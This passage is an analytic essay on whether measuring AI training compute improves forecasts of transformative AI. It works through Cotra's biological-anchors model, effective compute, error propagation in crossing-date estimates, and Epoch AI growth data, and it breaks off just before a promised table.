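# Does Tracking AI Compute Help Forecast Transformative AI When the Compute Needed Is Uncertain by Ten or More Orders of Magnitude?

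## The argument and the terms it uses

A forecast of transformative AI estimates when artificial intelligence will bring a change comparable to the industrial revolution. Some forecasters treat computation as the main limit on AI progress. They estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and project how much developers will be able to afford in each future year. The forecast is roughly the first year in which developers can afford the required amount.

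The best-known example is a 2020 report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her method, called biological anchors, uses brains, genomes and evolution to estimate how much computation transformative AI would require. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call it the most influential of the "compute-centric" models, but warn that modest changes to some of its inputs shift its forecast by decades.

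That sensitivity is the starting point of an argument against putting much effort into measuring compute, as the field calls computation. It has four steps:

1. The date of transformative AI depends on when the compute available for training reaches the amount that a transformative system requires.
2. Estimates of the required amount span ten or more powers of ten, a factor of at least ten billion.
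3. Researchers already know how much compute today's largest training runs use, to within a small factor.
4. So a better measurement of today's compute would barely change the forecast.

"Compute", "requires" and "change the forecast" can each mean more than one thing, and the conclusion is much stronger on some readings than others.

### Counting compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Cotra's report. FLOP measure the amount of computation, while FLOP per second measure the speed of hardware. A cluster that sustained 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would finish GPT-3's training in about 10⁵ seconds,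 a little over a day.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so twelve orders of magnitude is a factor of a trillion, though the phrase makes it sound smaller. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) tries to convey the scale by imagining a fairy who makes every computer on Earth a trillion times faster in 2016. AlphaStar, the program that the AI company DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. In the fairy's world, DeepMind uses 10³⁵ FLOP instead, and students with laptops also have a trillion times more compute.

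Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less compute. Cotra relied on a measurement by Hernandez and Brown, which Alexander quotes at length. Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of image-recognition models until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 model. The best model of 2019 needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. Over those seven years, the compute needed for that accuracy halved about every 16 months.

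Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a stated base year. Suppose the base year is 2020 and methods become three times as efficient each year. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022 then counts as 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, because a developer with 2020 methods would have needed nine times as much compute to match it. A forecaster has to count the algorithmic gain exactly once, either as an increase in the effective compute available or as a decrease in the amount required.

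The exchange rate between better methods and more compute is less solid than the definition suggests. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021), a long attack on Cotra's method, Paul Christiano described a comparison of old and new chess programs. With modern software, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. There is no comparable figure for the playing strength of 2015, because the old programs basically do not scale up that far. Mark Xu argued that the conversion rate between later compute and its 2020 equivalent changes fairly predictably over time, even as researchers replace one method with the next, so a forecaster can extrapolate it. Vanessa Kosoy asked in reply what such an equivalent could mean, because if 2020 methods hit diminishing returns, they might need an astronomical amount of compute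 to match a later method. Kokotajlo answered that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough to build transformative AI with 2020 methods, which is a judgment about the compute required, not a measurement of the exchange rate. Effective compute is therefore a good measure across small gaps in performance but a more speculative one across the very large gap between 2020's models and transformative AI.

### The requirement and the crossing rule

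The compute requirement is the least training compute that would produce transformative AI with the methods of a stated year. Kokotajlo makes this quantity less abstract by imagining a fairy who provides a trillion times more compute, then asking whether someone would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020. This is equivalent to asking whether the requirement with 2020 methods is 10³⁵ FLOP or less. Nobody can run the experiment, so forecasters give a requirement distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible values on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's distribution gives non-negligible probability to amounts from 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP.

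The requirement also depends on what counts as transformative. Kokotajlo uses the standard definition, a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution or larger. Some forecasters turn this into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky means AI that can automate essentially all the human work that advances science and technology. Other forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. The choice of definition can change the forecast date by decades. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues review, the median date was 2047 for machines able to outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

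With these terms the crossing rule is short: transformative AI becomes possible when effective compute first reaches the compute requirement. If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, the wait is

years to crossing = log₁₀(R ÷ E) ÷ log₁₀(g),

where R is the requirement, E is effective compute now and g is the yearly growth factor. The top of the fraction is the number of orders of magnitude still to cover, and the bottom is the number covered each year. From GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to a requirement of 10³⁵ is twelve orders of magnitude. At growth of 3.6 times a year, which Alexander gives as the rate that Cotra expected, the crossing takes about 22 years. At 10.7 times a year, the rate he takes from later data, it takes a little under 12.

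Karnofsky states the same rule in terms of money, so the crossing comes when AI developers can afford the training run. His version makes it clearer that cheaper hardware, larger budgets and better methods each increase effective compute.

The crossing makes transformative AI possible but not certain, and it could arrive later or earlier. Karnofsky notes that a developer also needs researchers, experiments and some way of giving the model a huge number of tries at the tasks that count, any of which could take longer than paying for the chips. But training one giant model is an unusually brute-force approach, and a cleverer one could succeed earlier. For that reason, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks compute, describes Cotra's question as a "soft upper bound" on the date in its guide to the report. Step 1 of the argument still holds if "depends on" means that the crossing strongly influences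 the date without fully determining it.

### Three things that tracking can measure

People who speak of tracking compute may mean any of three activities.

The level is how much compute developers use now. It is the only one that step 3 mentions. Even here, "a small factor" slightly understates the uncertainty, since Sarma and colleagues observe that developers often keep such figures private and that outsiders have trouble verifying them. Under the crossing rule, this hardly matters. If effective compute grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, an estimate of the level that is wrong by a factor of three moves the crossing date by less than six months.

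The growth rate is how fast compute is rising. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models has grown roughly four to six times a year since 2010, before any allowance for better methods. An error in the growth rate accumulates over time, unlike an error in the level, which shifts the crossing date once. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years for fifty years, a fall by a factor of about a million. Matthew Barnett (2022), in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, preferred a halving time of three to four years. At 3.5 years, the price would fall by a factor of about 20,000 over the same period. The two assumptions give similar prices for the first five years but differ by a factor of about fifty after fifty years.

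The path is how compute will rise in future, including where the rise slows or stops. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra assumed that hardware gains level off after six orders of magnitude and that spending on a training run stops rising at 1% of the GDP of the largest country. A commenter on Barnett's post gave a reason to expect such limits. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years and the world economy about every 25, so if those trends continued, a single factory would cost the whole of world output by about 2080. Others in the thread replied that each factory also produces far more than its predecessors. Forecasting the path depends on questions like these, which can't be answered by counting the FLOP in last year's models more precisely.

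### Two ways to be informative

"Barely changes the forecast" is also ambiguous. A measurement can narrow a forecast's range, for example from forty years to twenty, or move its centre and leave the range about as wide as before. A forecaster who learns that the most likely date is 2030 rather than 2043 has learned something important, even if the uncertainty on either side is unchanged.

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model, with a median date for AGI of 2043. John Crox later compared its inputs with Epoch AI's data and projections, and Alexander reports that the same model with the newer figures gives 2030. The median moved 13 years without any new information about the compute requirement, mostly because algorithmic progress had run at about 200% a year rather than the roughly 30% the older models assumed.

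The argument is strongest about the level of compute, where it holds in both senses. An error of a factor of two or three is tiny beside ten orders of magnitude, so correcting it cannot narrow the forecast much and moves the centre by only months. The argument is only partly right about the growth rate. Knowing the rate perfectly would leave the requirement just as uncertain in orders of magnitude, but the rate determines how many years that uncertainty spans. Ten orders of magnitude take about 18 years to cross if compute grows 3.6 times a year, and fewer than ten if it grows 10.7 times (the variance calculation in "Turning a range of compute into a range of dates" treats this properly). The argument's four steps do not address the path. If compute levels off, requirements above the plateau will not be met by this route, rather than being met late, and this can alter both the centre and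 the width of a forecast.

The argument that tracking compute helps little because knowing today's level helps little also assumes that the growth rate and path of compute are either already well known or unimportant. Neither assumption looks safe, since the assumed growth rates were far from the actual ones.

### Who makes the argument

The argument has no standard source, and the closest published arguments differ from it in important ways. Barnett, whose argument is the most similar, points out that Cotra's distribution for the compute needed spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and concludes that the model should not narrow anyone's uncertainty by much. Before 2020 he had thought AI was "very roughly 10 to 100 years away", and the report did not change his view much. But his main complaint is that Cotra used single best guesses for hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending,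 which are uncertain too. He is criticizing the model's confidence, which is more reason to study the growth rate and the path.

A forum commenter on Cotra's report argued that the more of the uncertainty a reader places in the conversion from brain compute to machine compute, the less useful the report is, but doubted that the conversion is that uncertain. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, agreed that hardware is informative in general, but added that software advances might still change the amount of hardware AGI needs by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and be much harder to predict.

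Yudkowsky's position supports the argument less than it may seem to. As Alexander summarises the dispute, Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected some change of method that no smooth measure of algorithmic progress could capture. Someone who holds that view rejects step 1 and so doesn't need the other three steps.

The main replies to the argument are these:

- Compute is growing so fast that developers may cross a large part of the range within a decade or so, which is a reason to put more probability on those years, as Carl Shulman argued beneath Yudkowsky's essay.
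- A wide range can still set bounds on a forecast, a use that Karnofsky defends in a follow-up on "bounding, not pinpointing" AI timelines.
- Evidence can rule out the ends of the range, for example when developers have already spent a given amount of compute without producing transformative AI.
- What AI systems can already do is evidence about the requirement, so the range need not stay as wide as it was in 2020.
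- Planners can use a forecast to choose which scenarios to prepare for without first agreeing on a date, as Sarma and colleagues recommend.

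## Setting out how much compute might be needed

A probability distribution over the compute required can be wide because informed people disagree about how training works, or because its author added width as a precaution. To tell which, a forecaster has to examine the distribution's components. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) considers six hypotheses about how much compute transformative AI (TAI) would require, gives each a distribution and a weight, and combines them. Its estimates assume the methods of 2020, including what researchers could have designed from them within about two to five years of trying.

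### The training formula

Four of the six hypotheses, which together carry 75% of the weight, use one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the computation that the model performs per subjective second, meaning the amount of experience that a person would get through in one second, however fast the hardware runs.
- H is the effective horizon length: how many subjective seconds a model has to act before its developers can tell whether it is doing better than a slightly different version. In text prediction every word gives feedback, so H is about a second. For a skill like running a company, it could be years.
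- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- K and α are constants fitted to existing models. K × P^α is the number of horizons, or data points, that a model with P parameters needs. In a worked example Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, so doubling the parameters takes about 74% more data.

Cotra bases F on the human brain, which she takes to perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She draws on a report by Joseph Carlsmith for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), for which he consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the brain's computation. The simplest argument for the figure is that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing roughly once a second. Cotra assumes that an artificial model would need ten times as much computation as the brain, which gives 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

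Cotra derives P from F. A typical neural network performs between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time it runs, and it would have to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second to keep up with human speech and reactions. Cotra settles on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second based on these ranges, so her central model has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

Her medium-horizon hypothesis has a median H of 8.8 hours, or 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds. With the central values, the calculation runs:

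1. P^0.8 is (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8, or about 3.8 × 10¹¹.
2. Multiplying by 1,700 gives 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points.
3. At 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds each, these amount to 2 × 10¹⁹ subjective seconds, or about 660 billion years of experience.
4. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, training takes 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

Cotra's median is 3 × 10³⁴, about seven times lower, probably because she applied the formula to the full distributions of the inputs rather than to their central values. The same arithmetic gives 2 × 10³² for short horizons and 2 × 10³⁸ for long ones, compared with her medians of 10³¹ and 10³⁸. These discrepancies, of up to a factor of 20, are small next to the ranges involved here.

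She also applies the formula to a smaller problem, a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. With a horizon of one hour and a brain somewhere between a bee's and a mouse's, training takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and costs about $200 million, which she offers as the reason nobody had done it by 2020. (The sum as printed has 10¹¹ parameters in it, which would give 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Her answer follows from the 3 × 10⁹ parameters that she specifies just before.)

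### The six hypotheses

| Hypothesis | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32, scaled up about 1,000 times | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | The formula, with H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The formula, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes and H from 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
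| Medium horizon | The formula, with H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The formula, with H from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | No estimate | None | 10% |

Later summaries don't always match these figures. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP and counts five anchors. Cotra's own text also has a slip. It starts the long-horizon range at 8.8 hours, but she says each of the three ranges covers three orders of magnitude, which puts the start at 12 days.

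The case for short horizons is that a lot of valuable work consists of brief, repetitive tasks. A customer-service model mostly has to produce a sensible next sentence, and a coding model can learn from whether its code runs. Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for nearly all the compute used in training.

Her case for long horizons starts from how inefficiently neural networks learn. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of text and was still much less useful than a person at almost any job involving language. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution seems to have produced that ability by selecting among animals over whole generations, so training a model to have it might require feedback at intervals of months or years.

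Cotra puts most weight on medium horizons because she sees several ways to shorten a long one. Human overseers can reward behaviour that tends to pay off later, and developers can build a long piece of reasoning out of short steps. A model may also perform well enough without mastering the long-range part of a task. For example, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, and its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

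The other three hypotheses get less weight, and Cotra says that she investigated them more briefly. The lifetime anchor multiplies 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. She raises this by three orders of magnitude, "somewhat arbitrarily", because existing models already needed far more data than a person sees, with GPT-3 using about 100 lifetimes' worth. Excluding amounts of compute that developers had already tried then raises the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP (see "Ruling out the low and high ends of the range").

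The genome hypothesis keeps the brain-sized computation and the long horizon but cuts the parameters to 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains, rather than through the far larger space of possible brains. Cotra doubts that researchers could quickly design anything so compact. She also notes that, under this hypothesis, the game-learning model would have cost only two or three million dollars, yet nobody had produced one.

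For the evolution anchor, Cotra treats about 10²¹ small worms, each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, as a good enough approximation of the average population of our ancestors. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, they would perform 10⁴¹ FLOP. By this count, AlphaStar's training used less computation than one second of evolution, and its closest match would be a jellyfish-like animal. Cotra takes AlphaStar's actual skill as a sign that developers can do much better than evolution. This is one reason she gives only a 10% probability that the compute requirement is higher than everything in the table. She could see a case for 25%, but not for 50%.

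These weights are nearly symmetrical around the medium-horizon hypothesis, with 35% below it and 35% above. This is why throwing out every anchor except the middle one barely changes the model's central estimate, as *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* observes. Doing so does make the distribution much narrower.

### Where the width comes from

Cotra calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She considers anything from one second to several years plausible. Her three horizon ranges together cover nine orders of magnitude, and training compute rises in proportion to the horizon. In one of her illustrations, a fraction q of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder goes to skills that take ten times as long, and so on up to a billion seconds. Nobody knows what q would be, but the average horizon is 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if it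 is 0.8, which puts the compute requirements about five orders of magnitude apart.

To compare this with the other sources of uncertainty, we can roughly calculate how uncertain the requirement would be if every hypothesis gave an exact number, its median, and the only question were which one to believe. With Cotra's weights, the three hypotheses that differ in horizon length give a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 2.6 orders of magnitude. Adding the lifetime, genome and evolution hypotheses raises it to about 3.5.

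The size of the model matters about as much as the horizon. Cotra's range for the required size runs from roughly three orders of magnitude smaller than a brain to three larger. The formula magnifies this uncertainty, because a model that does ten times as much computation also has ten times as many parameters and so needs more data. Each order of magnitude in F adds 1.8 orders of magnitude to training compute. If her range covers 90% of the probability, model size alone contributes a standard deviation of about 3.3 orders of magnitude, somewhat more than the choice of horizon.

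That doesn't show that Cotra was wrong about which input is least certain, because she chose the spread for model size partly to get the total spread she wanted. She wanted to add about five orders of magnitude of uncertainty in training compute, in either direction, to each anchor, and she divided this between model size and the scaling constants. For the lifetime and evolution hypotheses, she added the spread directly by multiplying each anchor by a skewed distribution. Its standard deviation is about five orders of magnitude, based on her beliefs about algorithmic progress. These two hypotheses have only 15% of the weight, but they account for much of the probability at the far ends of the range.

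The scaling constants have turned out to matter less. In 2022 new research on language models found that data should grow in proportion to parameters, which makes α equal to 1 instead of 0.8. This was a substantial correction to the theory of how to train models, but it raises the compute requirement by only one order of magnitude over what Cotra's exponent implied if a transformative model is 100,000 times larger than current ones, as Jacob Hilton calculated in a comment on *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a link post by nostalgebraist (2022).

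### Later estimates

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth, uses a central compute requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP and a range from 10^33 to 10^41. Both come from Cotra's distribution, so *GATE*'s agreement with Cotra is not additional evidence about how much compute is needed.

*GATE* also applies the borrowed figures to an AI that can automate every task, which is a higher bar than Cotra's. It measures effective compute from the start of 2025, while her distribution is for the methods of 2020, and it describes no adjustment for the years between. If methods improved threefold each year, as the later data in "The argument and the terms it uses" suggest, five years would lower the requirement by a factor of about 240. The range also excludes more than a quarter of Cotra's probability, with at least 12% below 10³³ and at least 15% above 10⁴¹, going by her medians and weights.

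Ahuja and Schmidt tried a different method in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft from a 2023 mentorship programme. They estimated how much computation the energy that the Earth has received from the Sun could have powered. An earlier version of this approach used the theoretical minimum energy for a computation, which gives a very high ceiling. Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the efficiency of the human brain, and then of the whole human body. This lowered the ceiling by four to six orders of magnitude, to 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP for the brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP for the body.

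Both figures are within a factor of five of Cotra's 10⁴¹, which is impressively close for two such different methods. The methods aren't fully independent, though, because estimating how many FLOP a brain gets from a joule of energy requires first estimating how many FLOP it performs. The new figures also bound only the computation that happened inside animals. Ahuja and Schmidt had hoped to estimate the compute needed to simulate the environment in which those animals evolved, but made little progress. If simulating a worm's surroundings took a thousand times as much computation as simulating its nervous system, re-running evolution would take about 10⁴⁴ FLOP.

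The sharpest disagreement is over how much computation the brain does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, argue that Cotra's figure is about five orders of magnitude too low and that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second. They attribute about three of those orders of magnitude to the complexity of neurons, citing an experiment in which researchers needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to reproduce the behaviour of a single real neuron. They attribute the other two to timing. A neuron fires about once a second but could fire about 100 times, and they argue that it computes at each of those opportunities, whether or not it fires.

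Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that training would take 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP, which they place toward the lower middle of Cotra's range. They think her data requirements are much too high. People become competent adults on about thirty years of experience, and the genome is too small to hold much information from evolution, so they see no reason in principle why an AI should need more data. A brain running at 10²¹ FLOP per second for thirty years would use about 10³⁰ FLOP, which is their lower figure. For the upper figure, they take an estimate of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the chip company Cerebras and correct it upward by eight orders of magnitude. They are pessimistic about 2043 less because of the training requirement than because of the cost of running such a model, which they put at $250,000 or more per hour on 2023 hardware.

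The same brain figure gives a very different answer in Cotra's formula. If F and P each rise by five orders of magnitude, the medium-horizon median rises by nine, from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10⁴³. So two forecasters could agree about the brain and still differ by thirteen orders of magnitude on training compute, because one believes an AI could learn from a single lifetime of data and the other extrapolates from the neural networks of 2020.

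### Too narrow or merely padded

A range is too narrow if a defensible change to one input pushes the answer outside it, and too wide if its author could narrow it without contradicting anyone's considered view.

By this standard, uncertainty about horizon length justifies the width it adds to the range. Cotra found that much of the disagreement over timelines among the people she talked to came from different intuitions about horizon length. Removing the short or the long end would mean rejecting some of those people's views, and in 2020 she had no experiment that could settle the question.

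The spread around the lifetime anchor is harder to defend. One standard deviation above its original median of 10²⁷ is 10³², which is higher than the short-horizon median. The hypotheses built on the formula already cover 10³² well, so the upper tail of the lifetime distribution mostly duplicates them. Cotra also chose the evolution anchor's median partly as a precaution. She believed that researchers could improve on natural selection in fairly straightforward ways, which would lower the median, but she left it at 10⁴¹ as "an easy fudge" in case she had underestimated how much computation evolution performed.

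Her medium-horizon distribution may be too narrow on the high side. Using the higher brain estimate in her formula gives a median nine orders of magnitude above hers, well beyond the five she was aiming for. The combined distribution still covers that result, but only because the evolution hypothesis and the 10% reserve happen to put probability there.

Epoch AI complains more generally that Cotra's model is highly complex and that its many free variables produce a very broad range. Each uncertain input does widen the range, but leaving out horizon length would only hide the uncertainty about it, so we can't tell from the number of variables whether a range is wider than it should be. A better check is to apply the method to a smaller goal that developers might reach sooner. The game-learning estimate is a prediction of this kind, and by *GATE*'s figures the largest training run had passed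 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the start of 2025. It is a fair test only if someone uses that much compute on that particular problem, with feedback roughly every hour.

### Doubting the formula itself

The formula itself could be wrong, in addition to its inputs being uncertain, and better values for the inputs would not fix that. A perfect measurement of the brain's computation would narrow the range for F, but it would not show that training a brain-sized network on enough data produces a transformative model.

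Cotra describes two ways the true requirement could exceed her long-horizon estimate. Existing training methods might be unable to find a transformative model, even in a space of networks that contains one, or they might work only at a much larger scale. She reserves 10% of her probability for such cases, under the label "more than any of these". She doesn't estimate the compute they would require, because the anchors give no way to do so, and when she converts compute into dates she assumes that transformative AI does not arrive this century in those cases.

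Cotra reserves no matching probability for a method unlike anything in the table that needs much less compute. The closest match in her distribution is the lifetime hypothesis, at 5%. Yudkowsky, who rejects the anchors altogether, would put much more weight on the discovery of such a method. Cotra has since changed her mind about some of this, and "Narrowing the range from what AI systems can already do" covers her 2022 revision.

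Forecasters often respond to doubts about a model by widening its range, but this leaves its central estimate unchanged. Suppose a forecaster puts 70% probability on the anchors and 30% on a new method that needs about 10²⁷ FLOP. Stretching Cotra's distribution equally in both directions would leave its median near 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Including the 30% chance of the new method would lower the median to about 10³² FLOP, if the anchors' distribution is roughly bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 4.6 orders of magnitude.

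## Turning a range of compute into a range of dates

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls the step from compute to dates "simple division", and that division also determines how much an error in each input matters.

### The wait and its errors

The crossing rule is easier to work with if every quantity is already a base-10 logarithm. Let R now stand for the logarithm of the requirement, C for that of effective compute today, and g for yearly growth in orders of magnitude, so that tenfold growth is g = 1. The wait in years is then

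T = (R − C) ÷ g.

If the errors in the three inputs are fairly small and independent of one another, the spread of the wait is roughly

σ_T² ≈ (σ_R ÷ g)² + (σ_C ÷ g)² + (T × σ_g ÷ g)²,

where σ stands for the standard deviation of each quantity. Dividing by g turns an error in R or C from orders into years. An error in g accumulates over the wait, which is why T appears in that term. The squares mean that the largest error dominates the total.

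Suppose transformative AI requires 10 orders of magnitude more compute than today's level, with a standard deviation of 4 orders. Today's level is itself uncertain by 0.3 orders (a factor of two), and compute grows by 1.0 ± 0.2 orders a year. The central estimate of the wait is then 10 years, with a total spread of about 4.5 years.

| Input | Years it adds to the spread by itself | Total spread if the forecaster knew it perfectly |
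|---|---|---|
| Requirement, R | 4 | 2.0 |
| Level, C | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Growth, g | 2 | 4.0 |

Measuring today's compute perfectly would narrow the spread of dates by less than four days. Knowing the growth rate perfectly would narrow it by almost six months, but most of the uncertainty would remain. So far, these results support the argument against tracking compute.

But g is also the number that everything else is divided by. If g is 0.5, or about 3.2 times a year, and its uncertainty is still 20%, the central wait doubles to 20 years and the spread doubles to 9. If the uncertainty stayed at 0.2 orders a year instead, the spread would be more than 11 years. A forecaster who used 0.5 when the true value was 1.0 would predict a date a decade too late, with a spread twice as wide as necessary, whatever they believed about the requirement.

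The formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate as the growth rate g becomes more uncertain. In the example, growth of 1.2 orders of magnitude a year brings the date forward by 1.7 years, while growth of 0.8 delays it by 2.5 years. Uncertainty about growth therefore extends the late end of the forecast range more than the early end.

### How well anyone knows the level

Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That makes C about 26.7 before adjusting for better methods.

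These estimates vary a lot in quality. Epoch AI grades its figure for one model, Doubao-pro, as high-precision because it could use the model's parameter count and dataset size. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only comments from Anthropic, its developer, suggesting that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars. From these it estimated 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶. If that range covers 90% of the probability, the standard deviation is 0.3 orders of magnitude, the same as in the example. Epoch AI calls its estimate for the larger Claude Opus 4 "speculative" because it rests partly on guesses about the size of related models.

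Epoch AI counts only notable models that developers have announced and whose compute it can estimate, so the largest known run is only a lower bound on the largest actual run. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and the leading developer is a year ahead of what it has disclosed, C is too low by 0.7. At g = 1, correcting this would move the crossing about eight months earlier.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and developers adjust it towards whatever produced correct answers, makes it less clear what to count. It was a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and is now the majority, according to Benjamin Todd in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2025, updated October 2026). This part of training is hard to estimate from parameter counts and dataset sizes, and developers publish little about it. The latest model also may not be the largest.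 A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on reinforcement learning and other later training for a smaller model.

Developers also run many experiments before the final run. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that these experiments are essential before a lab commits to a long and costly run. In September 2026, with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and serving users. If experiments took nine times as much compute as the final run, including them would raise C by one order of magnitude. But the forecaster would then have to include them in the requirement too, which would cancel most of the change.

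None of this justifies measuring the level of compute more precisely. Even if the standard deviation of C were one order of magnitude, the total spread in the example would rise only from 4.5 years to 4.6.

### How fast training compute is growing

There is more than one growth rate to choose from. All the figures come from Epoch AI, mostly from the November 2026 update of its *Trends in AI*. The data-centre figure comes from its records of the largest sites.

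| What is growing | Growth per year | Orders per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 0.70 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 0.54 |
| Capacity of the largest AI data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 0.52 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 0.40 |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 0.17 |

The past growth rate of training compute is known precisely. Epoch AI's 90% interval is a factor of four to six a year, which is a standard deviation of only about 0.05 orders of magnitude. It is harder to tell how long training compute can keep growing at twice the rate of chip sales. Growth in chip sales has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant.

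A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if the developer takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's use grew fivefold a year while world capacity grew 2.6-fold, it would need all of that capacity within about three years. Epoch AI reported on its *Publications* page in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At the current rate of improvement in chips, that is enough to increase compute about sixfold a year at Anthropic and 4.5-fold at OpenAI.

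It is reasonable to assume that compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year for the next year or two, and by something nearer 0.4 a year after that. Thomas Kwa assumes the lower rate from the start in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note for METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. In his model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and about twofold in 2030, with growth slowing to 1.25-fold a year by 2058.

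### How fast methods are improving

Estimates of algorithmic progress are far less precise. The most direct method is to pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the compute needed to reach it fell across successive models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this method and found yearly reductions ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of around 10-fold, but describes it as quite unreliable because there are so few models to compare. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* applied a similar method to a different index of capability. Its headline figure is an average that depends on subjective weights for the capability levels.

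This approach may overstate progress towards transformative AI, because matching an existing model can be much easier than being the first to reach its level. Developers can train a small model on the output of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. That lowers the cost of matching the stronger model but doesn't help anyone build it.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead works backwards from the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. It calculates how fast effective compute must have grown to produce that growth, then subtracts the growth in training compute. The remainder is algorithmic progress of about 3.5 times a year. The calculation depends on how strongly task length responds to compute, which the paper could estimate from only two families of models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

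Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, collects published estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he admits that it might change from day to day. In orders of magnitude, his guess is 1.0 a year with a standard deviation of about 0.55, roughly ten times the uncertainty in the growth of training compute.

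The rate of algorithmic progress also affects the estimate of today's level of compute. Step 3 of the argument, that researchers know this level to within a small factor, is true of raw FLOP, but the waiting-time formula uses effective compute. Cotra's requirement assumes 2020 methods, so C has to include about six years of algorithmic progress, and any error in the yearly rate compounds over those six years. The table below shows the effect for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, using Cotra's medium-horizon median requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

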